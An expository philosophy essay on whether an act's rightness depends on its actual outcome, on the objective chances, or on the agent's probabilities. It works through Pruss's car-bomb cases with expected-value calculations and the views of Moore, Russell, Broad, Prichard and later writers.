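# Does the right act depend on how things turn out, on the objective chances, or on the agent's own probabilities?

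## What is the dispute about?

People often judge an act by its consequences, but an agent cannot always be sure what those will be. The dispute is about whether the judgement should then depend on what actually happened, on how likely the possible results were when the agent chose, or on how likely the agent thought they were. These standards usually give the same verdict, but they differ when someone acts on a false belief or when something very improbable happens.

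*Externalism about prudential reasons*, a blog post by the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2010), describes a driver who is bleeding badly and needs to get to hospital. No ambulance is available, so she gets into her car, not knowing that somebody has wired the ignition to a bomb. Some people say that, as a matter of prudence, she should leave the key alone and treat the wound herself, since that has better consequences than turning the key. Pruss calls someone who gives this answer a "consequences externalist". Consequence externalism is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on the consequences of the options, whatever the agent believes or could know.

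The story has four versions. In the *hidden bomb*, the driver doesn't know about the bomb, turns the key and dies. In the *lucky ignition*, the driver doesn't know about the bomb either, but the electrons from the battery tunnel around its igniter and reach the spark plug, so the engine starts and the driver lives, unaware of the danger. As far as anyone knows, physics leaves a minute chance of this (tunnelling is the quantum effect by which a particle appears on the far side of a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb). In the *unlucky ignition*, which Pruss describes in a comment below his post, there is no bomb and the car is in perfect order, but when the driver turns the key the spark tunnels into the fuel tank and the car explodes. In the *known bomb*, which Pruss does not discuss, the driver knows about the bomb, turns the key anyway, and survives because the electrons tunnel around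 the igniter, as in the lucky ignition.

Pruss argues from these cases that someone who judges acts by their consequences should conclude that the right act depends on the agent's subjective probabilities. Understanding his argument and his opponents' possible replies requires a few terms.

### Acts, outcomes and open futures

An act here is one of the things an agent can do in a given situation. The driver can either turn the key or stay put and treat the wound. An outcome is a way things may go if she does one of these acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the act itself and everything it causes as consequences of the act, so the outcome of turning the key can include the drive, the surgery and the years of life afterwards. The value of an outcome is a number for how good it is, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

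The claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences has a problem, because an agent performs only one of the acts open to her. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that an act nobody performs has no consequences, so the act that was performed trivially has both the best and the worst. The charitable reading is that the right act is the one that *would* have the best consequences if the agent performed it. This reading relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Pruss's externalist seems to need two counterfactuals: if the driver turned the key, the bomb would explode and she would die at once, and if she didn't turn it, she would live longer.

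Whether there is a fact about how an act would have turned out depends in part on whether determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* loosely defines determinism as the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes how things go afterwards. Indeterminism is the thesis that they leave more than one future open. According to the topic summary on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, each act has only one possible outcome under determinism, while under indeterminism there may be no fact about which outcome an act would have had, only a spread of probabilities over the outcomes it could have had.

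### Three things called probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts of probability: a physical concept, which applies to things in the world regardless of what anyone thinks; an agent's degree of confidence; and the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim.

Suppose somebody is about to throw a fair die and trap it under a cup. Before the throw, the objective chance of a six is 1/6. An objective chance is a probability that belongs to the world at a time, and it does not depend on anybody's opinion. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), gave the example of the chance that a radioactive atom will decay over the next twelve months. Once the die has landed under the cup, the chance of a six is 1 if the die shows a six and 0 if it does not. An observer who cannot see through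 the cup should be as unsure as before. Her credence in a six, which is her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is still 1/6.

Evidential probability is harder to tell apart from credence here, because a sensible observer's credence matches it. A less sensible observer, who has watched ten throws without a six and feels sure that one is due, may have a credence of 1/2 in a six, even though what he knows about fair dice still supports 1/6.

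The change in the chance when the die lands is easy to miss but important. Lewis gave the example of a walker who enters a labyrinth at eleven o'clock and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% when she sets out, 26% at half past eleven after some bad turns, and 78% at a quarter to twelve. At 11:49 she arrives, and from then on the chance is 100%. "What's past is no longer chancy," Lewis wrote. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, thinks this has some claim to be a platitude, and defends it for the chances of the actual world. He names Carl Hoefer and Christopher Meacham as dissenters. For Hoefer, chances do not vary with time at all. On his usage, the die under the cup would keep its chance of 1/6, and only how much people are in a position to find out would change after the throw. This report follows Lewis's usage.

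One might also doubt that a thrown die involves chance, rather than just mechanics too complicated to follow. Lewis considered the same doubt about coins. He thought tossing a coin was a real chance process, since air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance, and he invited anyone who doubted that the chance was exactly one half to think of radioactive decay instead. According to *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, he also held that chance and determinism are incompatible. If he was right, assigning a chance of 1/6 before the throw assumes that the world is indeterministic.

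### The three views

To judge an act by probabilities, one needs a way to combine them with values. The standard way is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the results. For an act *A* with possible outcomes *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on,

EV(*A*) = P(*O*₁ given *A*) × V(*O*₁) + P(*O*₂ given *A*) × V(*O*₂) + …

where P stands for probability and V for value. The formula leaves open which kind of probability to put in. Chances, credences and evidential probabilities all fit, and the answers can differ. With that, the three positions in the dispute are these:

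- On the outcome view, an act is right if and only if no alternative would in fact have had a better result.
- On the chance view, an act is right if and only if it has the highest expected value by the objective chances at the time of choice.
- On the subjective-probability view, an act is right if and only if it has the highest expected value by the agent's probabilities, which may be either the credences she has (the credence version) or the probabilities her evidence supports (the evidence version).

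If two acts tie for the highest expected value, both are right.

The terminology varies a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes an "objective" or fact-relative sense of "ought", a "subjective" or belief-relative sense, and a "prospective" or evidence-relative sense. "Objective" is ambiguous, because philosophers often use it both for theories on which rightness depends on actual consequences and for theories on which it depends on objectively probable ones, as the encyclopedia's article on consequentialism notes. Consequence externalism can likewise mean the outcome view or the chance view, since neither the actual result nor the chances depend on what the agent believes. An externalist can discuss the hidden bomb case without choosing between the two, because the driver dies and her death was almost certain.

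In PhilPapers' example, a die has landed on six under a cup, but the player does not know it. She can pay six dollars to have the cup lifted, and she will get twelve if the die shows a six. By her credences, she has a one-in-six chance of getting twelve dollars, so the bet is worth two dollars but costs six. On the subjective-probability view, she should therefore keep her money. On the outcome view, she should pay, because she would win. On the chance view, she should also pay, because the die has already landed and the chance of a six is now 1. If she must instead pay before the throw, the chance of a six is 1/6, the same as her credence, so she should keep her money on the chance view too. On the outcome view, paying would still have been right if a six then comes up.

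All three views are criteria of rightness. They state what makes an act right, and someone can accept one without recommending it as a method for making decisions. R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in 1971, and most consequentialists rely on it. The encyclopedia's article on consequentialism offers two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers plan their shots without calculating forces. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but an investor's best procedure may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone. So the driver's inability to apply the outcome view is no objection to it as a criterion of rightness. Nor does the subjective-probability view require her to calculate probabilities before she acts.

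### The four cases in numbers

Suppose, to make the comparison exact, that reaching hospital is worth 100, death is worth 0, and treating the wound at home is certain to yield 60. (This ignores the tiny chance, which Pruss mentions, that a quantum event heats the bomb and sets it off even if the driver leaves the key alone.) Suppose also that turning the key has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing no harm if the ignition is wired to a bomb, and the same chance of causing an explosion if the car is sound. A driver who does not know of any bomb has a credence of one in a million that there is one, and her evidence supports the same figure, so the two versions of the subjective-probability view agree.

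The outcome view requires no calculation. Turning the key led to either 100 or 0, and staying would have led to 60.

For the chance view, what counts is the state of the car. If the ignition is wired, the expected value of turning the key is

(1/1,000,000,000,000) × 100 + (999,999,999,999/1,000,000,000,000) × 0 = 0.0000000001,

which is hopeless against 60. If the car is sound, the same two fractions change places and the expected value is 99.9999999999.

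On the subjective-probability view, whether turning the key is right depends on the driver's state of mind. If she does not know of a bomb, nearly all the risk she should consider comes from her one-in-a-million credence that there is one, and the expected value of turning the key is about 99.9999. If she knows about the bomb and how slim the chance of escape is, the expected value is 0.0000000001, the same as when calculated from the objective chances.

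| Case | What happens | Outcome view | Chance view | Subjective-probability view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bomb | Bomb, driver unaware, dies | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Lucky ignition | Bomb, driver unaware, survives | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Unlucky ignition | No bomb, driver unaware, dies | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Known bomb | Bomb, driver aware, survives | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

*Verdicts on turning the key.*

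Comparing the rows in pairs shows what each verdict depends on. The hidden bomb and the lucky ignition differ only in what happens after the key turns, and only the verdict of the outcome view changes. The hidden bomb and the unlucky ignition differ in the car, but the driver's beliefs and the outcome are the same, and only the verdict of the chance view changes. The lucky ignition and the known bomb both involve a bomb and end well, but the driver knows different things in each, so the verdict of the subjective-probability view changes.

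The exact figures matter little. With these values, turning the key is better than staying whenever the probability of getting to hospital is above 0.6. The last column would therefore change only if an unaware driver's credence that the key will kill her rose above 0.4. The table would look the same if the figure of one in a million were one in ten.

Pruss's question is about prudence, or what the driver should do for her own good. The moral question has the same form, except that the values have to cover everyone the act affects. The same three views are available, and the same patterns turn up in ordinary stories. In one from the encyclopedia's article on consequentialism, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, reasonably believing that it will help, but the bus has a freak accident and the runaway dies. This case is like the unlucky ignition, because the act was a good bet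 on both Alice's own probabilities and the objective chances, but the result was terrible. In another, a boy called Don feeds rotten meat to his little sister, not knowing that it can make her ill, and it does. The harm was objectively likely all along, as in the hidden bomb. If his sister had stayed well by some fluke, the case would have been like the lucky ignition. His mother, Carol, serves the same meat to her children knowing that it is rotten, because she does not want to buy more, and hopes for the best. They fall ill, but if they had stayed well, her case would have been like the known bomb.

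## Why judge an act by how it turned out?

On the outcome view, the driver in the hidden bomb case acts wrongly when she turns the key and the driver in the lucky ignition case acts rightly, although both do the same thing for the same reasons. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who gave the view its classic statement, accepted such verdicts, though he admitted in 1912 that they may seem outrageous.

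### Moore's criterion

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore defined a person's duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. An act is right, or permissible, if it will cause no less good than any alternative. So when two acts tie for the best result, both are right and neither is a duty.

He argued for this by elimination. To call an act somebody's absolute duty, he thought, is to say that doing it has a unique value. This can't mean that the act is the only good thing in the world, or the best, because the same would then have to be true of every other duty, which is impossible. The only remaining possibility is that the whole world will be better if the agent does it than if she does anything else. An act's effects contribute to the value of the world just as the act itself does, so the comparison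 has to include them.

In his elimination, Moore considered only the value that acts and their effects actually have, and left out expected value. A philosopher who thinks that duty is a matter of taking the best bet can agree that a dutiful act is unique in value, and say that it is unique in its expected value. In 1912 Moore appealed to a principle he found self-evident, that it is always wrong knowingly to make the world worse than it would otherwise have been. But this doesn't favour the outcome view either, because for someone who knows how each option will turn out, the act with the best result is also the best bet.

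People are probably drawn to the view more by the simpler thought that the point of acting well is to make things go well. If that is the point, an act that made things go worse failed, however good its prospects were. The driver wants to live, and a good chance of survival is worth having only because it may lead to survival.

Ordinary deliberation seems to fit this view. Someone who is unsure what to do usually tries to find out more about the world. If the driver noticed a strange wire under the dashboard, she would look to see where it went rather than wonder how confident she was. W. D. Ross, listing the considerations in favour of an objective standard in *The General Nature of What Is Right* (1939), pointed out that if duty depended on what we think, we could always discover it by reflection. In fact we often have to admit that we don't know what we ought to do. Advice seems to fit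 the view too. A passer-by who had seen somebody wiring the car would shout to the driver that she mustn't turn the key, and he would believe he was telling her the truth. David McCarthy thinks that duty depends on the agent's evidence, and in an abstract on PhilPapers he traces the main opposing argument to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who used cases involving bystanders.

Moore also appealed to what people say afterwards, writing in 1903 that we admit we failed to do our duty if someone later persuades us that another act would have produced more good. This argument is less convincing, because a traveller who took the sensible road and met a landslide might well say "I should have gone the other way" but may mean only that the other way would have been better. Few people in her position would admit that they had failed to do their duty.

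One objection to the outcome view is that it implies someone who did everything possible to choose well, but was unlucky, acted wrongly. Moore accepted this in 1912, but said that such a person is not to blame and may even deserve praise. He held that judgements of blame are about a second act, the act of blaming, and that blaming the unlucky does no good. He thought the objection looked stronger before the event, when an agent has every reason to think one course the best and it seems plain that he ought to take it. Moore replied that we would be justified in saying he ought to take it, although it might not be true. He also accepted that a person can deserve the strongest condemnation for doing what is actually right. Carol, the mother who knowingly serves rotten meat, would be an example if her children happened to stay well.

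### Russell, Broad and the place of probability

Bertrand Russell based his early ethics largely on Moore's, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bertrand Russell*, but on this point he disagreed. In *Philosophical Essays* (1910) he called the act with the best consequences the "most fortunate" act and denied that it is always the right one. Some men have done so much harm that the world would have been luckier if their nurses had killed them in infancy. A nurse who did so would still have acted wrongly, Russell thought, because the probability was that the killing would not have the best effects. (The example gets some of its force from elsewhere, since many people would think it wrong to kill a baby even if they knew it would do good.)

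Russell held that the objectively right act is the "wisest" one, the act that gives the greatest expectation of good on the available data. By "available data" he meant roughly the general body of current knowledge, the sort people want when they consult a doctor or a lawyer. If a cataclysm were going to end all life next week, preparing next year's *Nautical Almanac* would be wasted work. But nobody has reason to expect one, so the possibility doesn't affect whether the work is right.

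Four years later, C. D. Broad compared the two theories in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics* (1914) and thought that Russell's, once worked out, was much less plausible than it looked. A probability is always relative to some set of propositions, and Russell had been vague about which set. In the hidden bomb case, whoever wired the car knows about the bomb, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the bomb part of the available data. Broad's own reconstruction used the agent's beliefs about matters of fact, whether true or false, but required true premises about value and true principles of inference. So someone who wrongly believes that only pleasure is good, and correctly calculates that pushpin gives more of it than poetry, does not thereby act rightly in choosing pushpin.

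Broad also complained that "probably the most fortunate act" is ambiguous. Russell had defined the wisest act in two ways within a few lines, as the act that will probably be the most fortunate and as the act with the greatest expectation of good. These definitions can favour different acts. Using the earlier values of 100 for reaching hospital, 0 for death and 60 for staying at home, suppose the driver thinks it 55% likely that the car will start safely. Turning the key is then probably the most fortunate act, since it is more likely than not to give the best result. But its expected value is 55, compared with 60 for staying, so staying has the greater expectation of good. Broad saw that expected value would remove the ambiguity, but he doubted that multiplying a probability by a degree of goodness measures anything real.

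Moore needs probability too. As Broad put it, an act that is probably the most fortunate is actually right on Russell's view but only probably right on Moore's. An agent who accepts the outcome view and wants to act on it still has to estimate which act is right. The figures above show that she can't simply choose the act most likely to be right, because she would then gamble her life on a 55% chance when a decent alternative was certain. She needs a further account of how to choose under uncertainty. A well-known case about a doctor choosing among three drugs relies on this gap.

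Broad didn't think Moore's treatment of blame could replace that account. Moore seemed to want to explain the sense in which a conscientious but unlucky person acts rightly by saying that it is right to praise him. But praise is an act with its own consequences, and these may have little to do with the merits of the person praised. Broad pointed out that someone in the hands of a cruel despot who enjoys flattery might do best to praise his wicked acts, and that this would not make the acts right in any sense if the despot believed he was doing wrong. Rightness and blame can still be separated, but the example shows that whether someone is blameworthy can't depend on the effects of blaming him.

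### Prichard's lecture and Ross's change of mind

Ross once held that a man who carelessly sends back a borrowed book does the right act if it arrives, while a man who packs his carefully does not if the parcel goes astray, though his act is morally better. He gave up this view after hearing the argument of his Oxford colleague H. A. Prichard, whose 1932 lecture *Duty and Ignorance of Fact* appears in Prichard's *Moral Writings* (2002). Ross thought the argument conclusive and retold it at length.

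Prichard considered the rule that a person ought to support her needy parents. On an objective standard, she has this duty only if she in fact has parents in need and can do something that would help them. She may not know the first, and Prichard thought she could never know the second, because the effects of her actions are never wholly under her control. It would follow that nobody can know that she has any particular duty, or do something because she knows it is her duty. Ross noted that people could still know rules of the form "if you can help, you ought to".

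One might reply that Prichard's standard for knowledge is too high, and that people do know, for example, that a loud shout will wake a light sleeper. But this reply covers only immediate effects, and Moore's criterion includes the whole future. Moore himself concluded that we never have any reason to suppose that an act is our duty, because we know far too little about its remote effects.

Prichard's most effective example, which needs no theory of knowledge, is a motorist who is about to turn from a side road into a main road and wonders whether to slow down. On an objective standard, she has a duty to slow down only if there is traffic. If the road turns out to be empty, she should conclude that she was mistaken in thinking she had to. Prichard said the same of everything we do as a kind of insurance for other people. If slowing down delays her even a few seconds and brings no other benefit,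 on the outcome view it was wrong every time the road was clear. Moore could say that the motorist would have deserved blame for not slowing down. But most people think that slowing down was what she ought to have done, and they still think so after seeing that the road was empty.

Prichard also had an answer to the argument from advice. Suppose that A means to vote for one candidate, and B tries to persuade him that the candidates will behave differently from how he expects. Both seem to think that A's duty depends on how the candidates will really behave. But once the attempt is over, Prichard argued, we think that A's duty depends on what he then believes, whether or not B has convinced him. B was trying to change A's opinions so that a better act would become A's duty. This is awkward in the case of the passer-by, because on Prichard's account "You ought not to turn the key" is false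 when he starts to shout it, and becomes true only if the driver believes him. So the argument from advice still counts for something, although the side-road case counts heavily against it.

Prichard also claims in the lecture that people can be obliged only to "set" themselves to bring something about. A man who has become paralysed without knowing it makes the same effort to move his arm as he did before, and only the effort is his. If so, duty wouldn't require the arm to move, but that doesn't by itself refute the outcome view. As Ross acknowledges in his list of possible standards, one could still say that a person ought to make whichever effort would in fact do the most good. Ross rejected that standard because of cases like the side road, and he moved further from Moore than Prichard had by making duty depend on the agent's moral opinions as well as her opinions about the facts.

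### Feldman and other later defenders

The view still has defenders. Julia Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue*, extends it from acts to people. According to Onora O'Neill's summary on PhilPapers, Driver holds that characters are good if they typically produce good results. A disposition to seek treatment when badly hurt would then be good, even though it killed the driver in the hidden bomb case. Peter Graham defends the broader claim that moral obligation depends on the facts, not on the agent's evidence about them.

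Fred Feldman defends the outcome view against the complaint that it is useless in practice, since people often can't tell which act would have the best outcome. Many utilitarians respond to this complaint by bringing in expected value, either as a new criterion of rightness or as a decision method to use alongside the old criterion. In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006), Feldman argues that neither response answers the complaint.

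The wounded driver's position makes his conclusion plausible. To find the act with the highest expected value, she would have to list everything she could do and every way each act might turn out, including its effects on other people decades later, and then find a value and a probability for each outcome. She is losing blood and has no time for this, so she would use a rough substitute, such as comparing two or three options by their likeliest results. But a believer in the outcome view can use the same substitute. If a criterion of rightness should be rejected because it is too hard to apply, both criteria should be rejected.

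This removes one motive for abandoning the outcome view but gives no reason to adopt it. It also doesn't answer the objection from Prichard's motorist, which is that the view's verdict seems false, however easy or hard it was to reach. Feldman later proposed a theory with two levels, described in a 2012 abstract on PhilPapers. The theoretical level states what makes acts right and is not meant for practical use, and a separate practical level deals with agents who can't apply the theoretical one.

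### Beating Karpov

Another objection is that the outcome view requires the impossible. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) imagines that something important depends on her beating Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, in a chess championship. She could physically make each move in some series that would beat him, but she isn't good enough to beat him. Similarly, she argues, each of us could make the movements that would have the best consequences, but we can't produce those consequences because we don't know which movements would do so.

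Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sets the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. According to the outcome view, you ought to produce the best consequences in every possible situation.
2. In some possible situations, you cannot produce the best consequences.
3. You have a moral obligation to do something only if you can do it.
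4. So in those situations, you are under no obligation to bring about the best consequences.
5. So the outcome view is false.

Erik Carlson's first reply was to deny the second step. He compared producing the best consequences with opening a safe whose combination, unknown to you, is 448-961-5237. If you tried to dial those digits, you would succeed, and the safe would open. Carlson suggested that this is enough to make it true that you can open it. Howard-Snyder answered that nobody ordinarily talks this way. She thinks that, in the sense of "can" that matters for obligation, a person can do something only if choosing to do it would make it very likely that she does. Andrić agrees, citing an example from Eric Wiland. You could press, one after another, the keys that would produce an article explaining how to cure AIDS. If that meant you could write the article, common-sense morality would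 surely oblige you to write it, but it doesn't.

Carlson also questioned the first step. The outcome view requires people to perform whichever available act would have the best consequences. The novice can open by moving her king's pawn two squares, and she can make each of the later moves too, so she can do what the view requires. Andrić rejects Carlson's objections, but he too thinks the argument fails at the first step. He points out that a theory that assesses only available acts is automatically compatible with "ought implies can".

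This seems right. The description "producing the best consequences" picks out the act the novice ought to perform, but she needn't be able to carry out a plan under that description. Howard-Snyder could insist on a stricter principle, that people must be able to do their duty knowing, or at least believing, that it is their duty. Ross held something close to this, but Moore denied exactly this principle, so it isn't a premise both sides accept. Howard-Snyder also reports Andrew Cortens's objection that, by parallel reasoning, people who can't discover the correct moral theory would be unable to do what they ought. She replies that such people are rare, and that their ignorance is often their own fault.

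Even if Howard-Snyder's argument worked, it would be no reason to adopt the chance view. She says it applies with equal force when objective probabilities replace actual results, because finding out which act has the highest expected value on those probabilities is at least as hard as finding out which act will have the best results.

### Winning the lottery

Wiland's own argument, in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005), is harder to answer. He argues that whatever you do, you could almost certainly have done something else with even better consequences. If the outcome view is true, almost all of your acts are therefore wrong.

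In *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences* (2014), Crocker recalls giving a scheduled ethics lecture when he could have been at his office computer, typing the winning number into an online lottery and giving the money to charity. Nothing would have physically stopped him from hitting the right keys. He adds that small differences between acts can grow into vast ones over time, so a few of the enormous number of things a person could do at any moment would have far better results centuries later.

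Carlson's second reply makes this worse for the outcome view. A defender who insists that the novice can make the winning moves must also allow that the lecturer could have typed the winning digits. In the hidden bomb case, the driver could presumably make some sequence of movements that would, by luck, disconnect the bomb, and then drive safely to hospital. That would be worth 100, while staying at home is worth 60. So if every movement she could make counts as an alternative, staying at home is also wrong, and Pruss's externalist has given her bad advice by his own standard.

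One way to avoid this problem is to limit which alternatives count. Russell left out acts that the agent could not possibly think of. Moore rejected that limit because we accept that a man may fail in his duty by neglecting to think of what he might have done. The limit wouldn't help much anyway, since the lecturer could easily have thought of the winning number without knowing it would win. Crocker proposes comparing a manageable number of alternatives of the kind people actually consider, and lumping together the countless ways of doing each. "Playing the lottery" then becomes a single option, and the lecturer would almost certainly have lost if he had taken it. Crocker himself judges the options by their reasonably foreseeable consequences and gives up the objective criterion altogether. A defender of the outcome view could lump options together in the same way and still judge them by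 their actual results, but what is right would then depend partly on how someone happens to divide up the options, and on there being a fact about which number the lecturer would have picked.

A better answer is to accept Wiland's ratio and rely less on the plain verdicts "right" and "wrong". Hájek's standard statement of the view covers comparisons between two acts as well as the choice of the best. Giving the lecture was better than staying in bed would have been, and worse than winning the lottery for charity. In the hidden bomb case, staying at home is better than turning the key, however many lucky sequences would have been better still. Calling an act wrong then means only that the agent could have done something better, which Moore had already separated from blame.

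A defender who gives this answer, accepting that nearly every act is wrong, has to give up Moore's appeal to what people say afterwards. Nobody who learns last week's winning lottery number admits to having failed in a duty by not entering it. She must also concede that she is no longer using "wrong" in quite its ordinary sense.

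## Does an unlikely success refute judging acts by their consequences?

Moore's criterion compares an act's actual results with those the agent's other options would have had, so it requires that those options would have had definite results. Pruss begins by doubting that they would.

### The argument in steps

The argument in his blog post runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the consequence externalist, the driver should leave the key alone because that has better consequences than turning it.
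2. This requires two counterfactuals to be true: that she would die at once if she turned the key, and that she would live longer if she didn't.
3. As far as anyone knows, the world is indeterministic.
4. Unless there are facts about how chancy events would have gone, there are only objective chances at the time of the decision. The externalist must therefore count a counterfactual as true when the chance is high enough.
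5. In the lucky ignition, the chances were overwhelmingly against turning the key. So the driver acted wrongly, even though turning it had better consequences than the alternative.
6. That verdict goes against the idea behind consequence externalism.
7. The externalist can avoid it with a mixed rule, which judges the act the driver performed by its actual result and the other acts by their chances. But then turning the key was right, and if she hadn't turned it, turning it would have been wrong. This is very odd.
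8. So the externalist should probably abandon the view and move from objective to subjective probabilities.

The fourth step allows for an exception. Molinism traditionally holds that there is a fact about what a person would freely have done in a situation that never arose. If the same holds for everything undetermined, there is also a fact about where the electrons would have gone if the driver had turned the key. Pruss grants that the two counterfactuals would then be well defined, but sets the possibility aside.

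In the fourth step, the externalist also treats any outcome that is likely enough as what would happen, whereas the chance view weights every outcome by its chance. If a 99% chance is high enough, an act with a 1% risk of killing a thousand people counts as one that would kill nobody, but its expected value reflects the risk. The chances in the car cases are so extreme that both methods give the same verdicts, and the argument works equally well with expected values.

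### Wrong, although it ended well

How much of a problem it is for consequence externalists to call the driver's act wrong in the lucky ignition case depends on what attracted them to the view. If it was Moore's thought that duty consists in making things go as well as possible, the verdict conflicts with that thought, since her act made her life go best. But many people who say that the driver in the hidden bomb case should not turn the key may be thinking only of the bomb, which is dangerous whether or not she knows about it. The same bomb is there in the lucky ignition case. If a passer-by had warned her about it and she had turned the key anyway, he would still stand by his warning when the engine started, and would say that she had been unbelievably lucky.

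A commenter below the post suggested that the externalist can say an act was objectively wrong at the time but later turned out to have been objectively right, because what is objectively best changes as undetermined events become determined. The commenter added that people who take risks feel justified when things work out, and just because they work out. Pruss replied that if it is true later that something was not so at an earlier time, then it was not so at that earlier time. If turning the key was wrong at nine o'clock, it must still be true at ten o'clock that it was wrong at nine.

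He is right about this, because a later change in the chances doesn't change what they were earlier. When Lewis's walker reaches the centre of the labyrinth, it is still true that her chance of getting there was 26% at half past eleven. So if an act's rightness depends on the chances at the time of choice, later luck can't change whether the act was right.

The commenter next replied, more carefully, that perhaps an act can be the right thing to do "at the time" and the wrong thing "as it happened". If these are separate assessments, they don't contradict each other, just as a good bet can still lose. But the externalist then has two standards and still has to say which one determines what the driver ought to do. Here the commenter appealed to presentism, the thesis that only the present exists. The actual consequence didn't exist when the driver chose, so a presentist need not count it as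 a consequence at that time. The commenter also wondered whether the externalist would do better to accept Molinism.

Pruss agreed that either doctrine would remove the difficulty, and replied only that few philosophers will accept either, which is a point about their popularity. He may also have conceded too much to presentism. Presentists believe that only the present exists, but they will usually still want to say that if an act is right today, it will be true tomorrow that the act was right today.

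### The mixed rule

The externalist's other option is to use actual results wherever there are any. Pruss states the mixed rule in terms of counterfactuals. If the "if" part of a counterfactual is false, its truth depends on the chances, and if the "if" part is true, its truth depends on what happened. In the lucky ignition, "if she turned the key, she would die at once" is false, because she did turn it and she lived. "If she didn't turn it, she would live longer" is true, because the chance of her living longer if she stayed was high. (The post has "low" here, which is a slip.)

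He calls the rule messy but not crazy. An externalist has a good reason to end up with it. Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, relies on the standard view, found in Lewis's work, that a counterfactual is true if both its parts are true. On that view, "if she turned the key, she would survive" is true in the lucky ignition, however unlikely her survival was. An externalist who accepts this will judge turning the key by its actual result. If she also thinks there are no facts about how chancy events would have gone, she can use only chances to judge the acts the driver didn't perform.

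The act the driver performs counts for the value of its actual result, and any other act counts for its expected value. The table shows these values for the lucky ignition, where the car has a bomb, and the unlucky ignition, where it doesn't. Each case covers what the values are if the driver turns the key, as she does in the story, and what they would be if she had stayed instead.

| Case | What the driver does | Value of turning the key | Value of staying | Right act |
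|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky ignition | Turns the key | 100 (actual) | 60 (expected) | Turning the key |
| Lucky ignition | Stays | 0.0000000001 (expected) | 60 (actual) | Staying |
| Unlucky ignition | Turns the key | 0 (actual) | 60 (expected) | Staying |
| Unlucky ignition | Stays | 99.9999999999 (expected) | 60 (actual) | Turning the key |

*Verdicts of the mixed rule.*

In the lucky ignition, the right act is whichever one the driver performs, while in the unlucky ignition it is whichever one she doesn't perform. In the hidden bomb case, staying is right whatever she does, because turning the key is worth 0 if she turns it and almost exactly 0 if she doesn't.

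### Right only because she did it

The lucky ignition case is odd because the mixed rule violates normative invariance, the principle that whether an act is right does not depend on whether the agent performs it. Under that rule, turning the key is worth 100 if the driver turns it and almost nothing if she stays. Staying is worth 60, so turning the key is right only if she does it. Erik Carlson formulated the principle in 1995, though Gustafsson notes that Prichard had proposed something similar in his lecture on duty and ignorance.

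Some philosophers regard such a breach as a serious fault. John Broome has said it is quite implausible that what a person ought to do depends on what she does. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, quotes another argument, about deliberation, from Krister Bykvist and traces it to Carlson. Suppose an act is right only if you perform it. To find out whether it is right, you first have to know whether you will perform it. But if you believe you will, there is nothing left to deliberate about, and if you believe you won't, the act is no longer a serious possibility for you.

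This argument has little force against the mixed rule. Someone who judges acts by their actual results has already accepted that a criterion of rightness need not be a method for making decisions. The driver couldn't apply the rule in advance even if she knew she would turn the key, because she would also have to know what the electrons would do.

Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, does not think that violating normative invariance is enough to condemn a theory. He acknowledges that it seems paradoxical for an act's status to depend on whether someone performs it, but argues that this dependence is not in itself paradoxical. Howard-Snyder (2008), in *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!*, goes further and concludes that normative invariance is false. She offers five counterexamples and argues that any version modified to avoid them would have no interest or power.

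Spencer offers possible examples of his own, though he doesn't claim that any of them is irresistible. One, like the case of the driver, concerns prudence. A woman is deciding whether to move to a town or to Glad City. If she moves to Glad City, she will come to prefer it to the town, but if she moves to the town, she will come to be indifferent between them. Suppose that a move is prudent as long as no alternative would satisfy her actual preferences better. Then moving to the town is permissible if she moves there, but not if she moves to Glad City. In another example, a person can adopt one of two children and would benefit the second slightly more. If parents may give their own child a smaller benefit rather than give someone else's child a larger one, adopting the first child is permissible only if the person does adopt the first child.

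He calls an option "attractively permissible" if it is permissible when the agent chooses it but not when she chooses some alternative. Writing C(*x*) for the set of options that are permissible if the agent chooses *x*, the mixed rule gives these results in the lucky ignition:

C(turn) = {turn} and C(stay) = {stay}.

Both options are attractively permissible, and Spencer accepts that permissions of this kind are possible. Gustafsson also thinks breaches of invariance need not be very worrying as long as the agent can still comply with the theory. The driver in the lucky ignition complies by turning the key, and she would also have complied by staying.

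An externalist could therefore come to accept the oddity in the original post. Something like it already seems natural with lotteries. A woman who wins a fortune on a ticket may well think she was right to buy it, although if she hadn't bought one, nobody would have said she should have.

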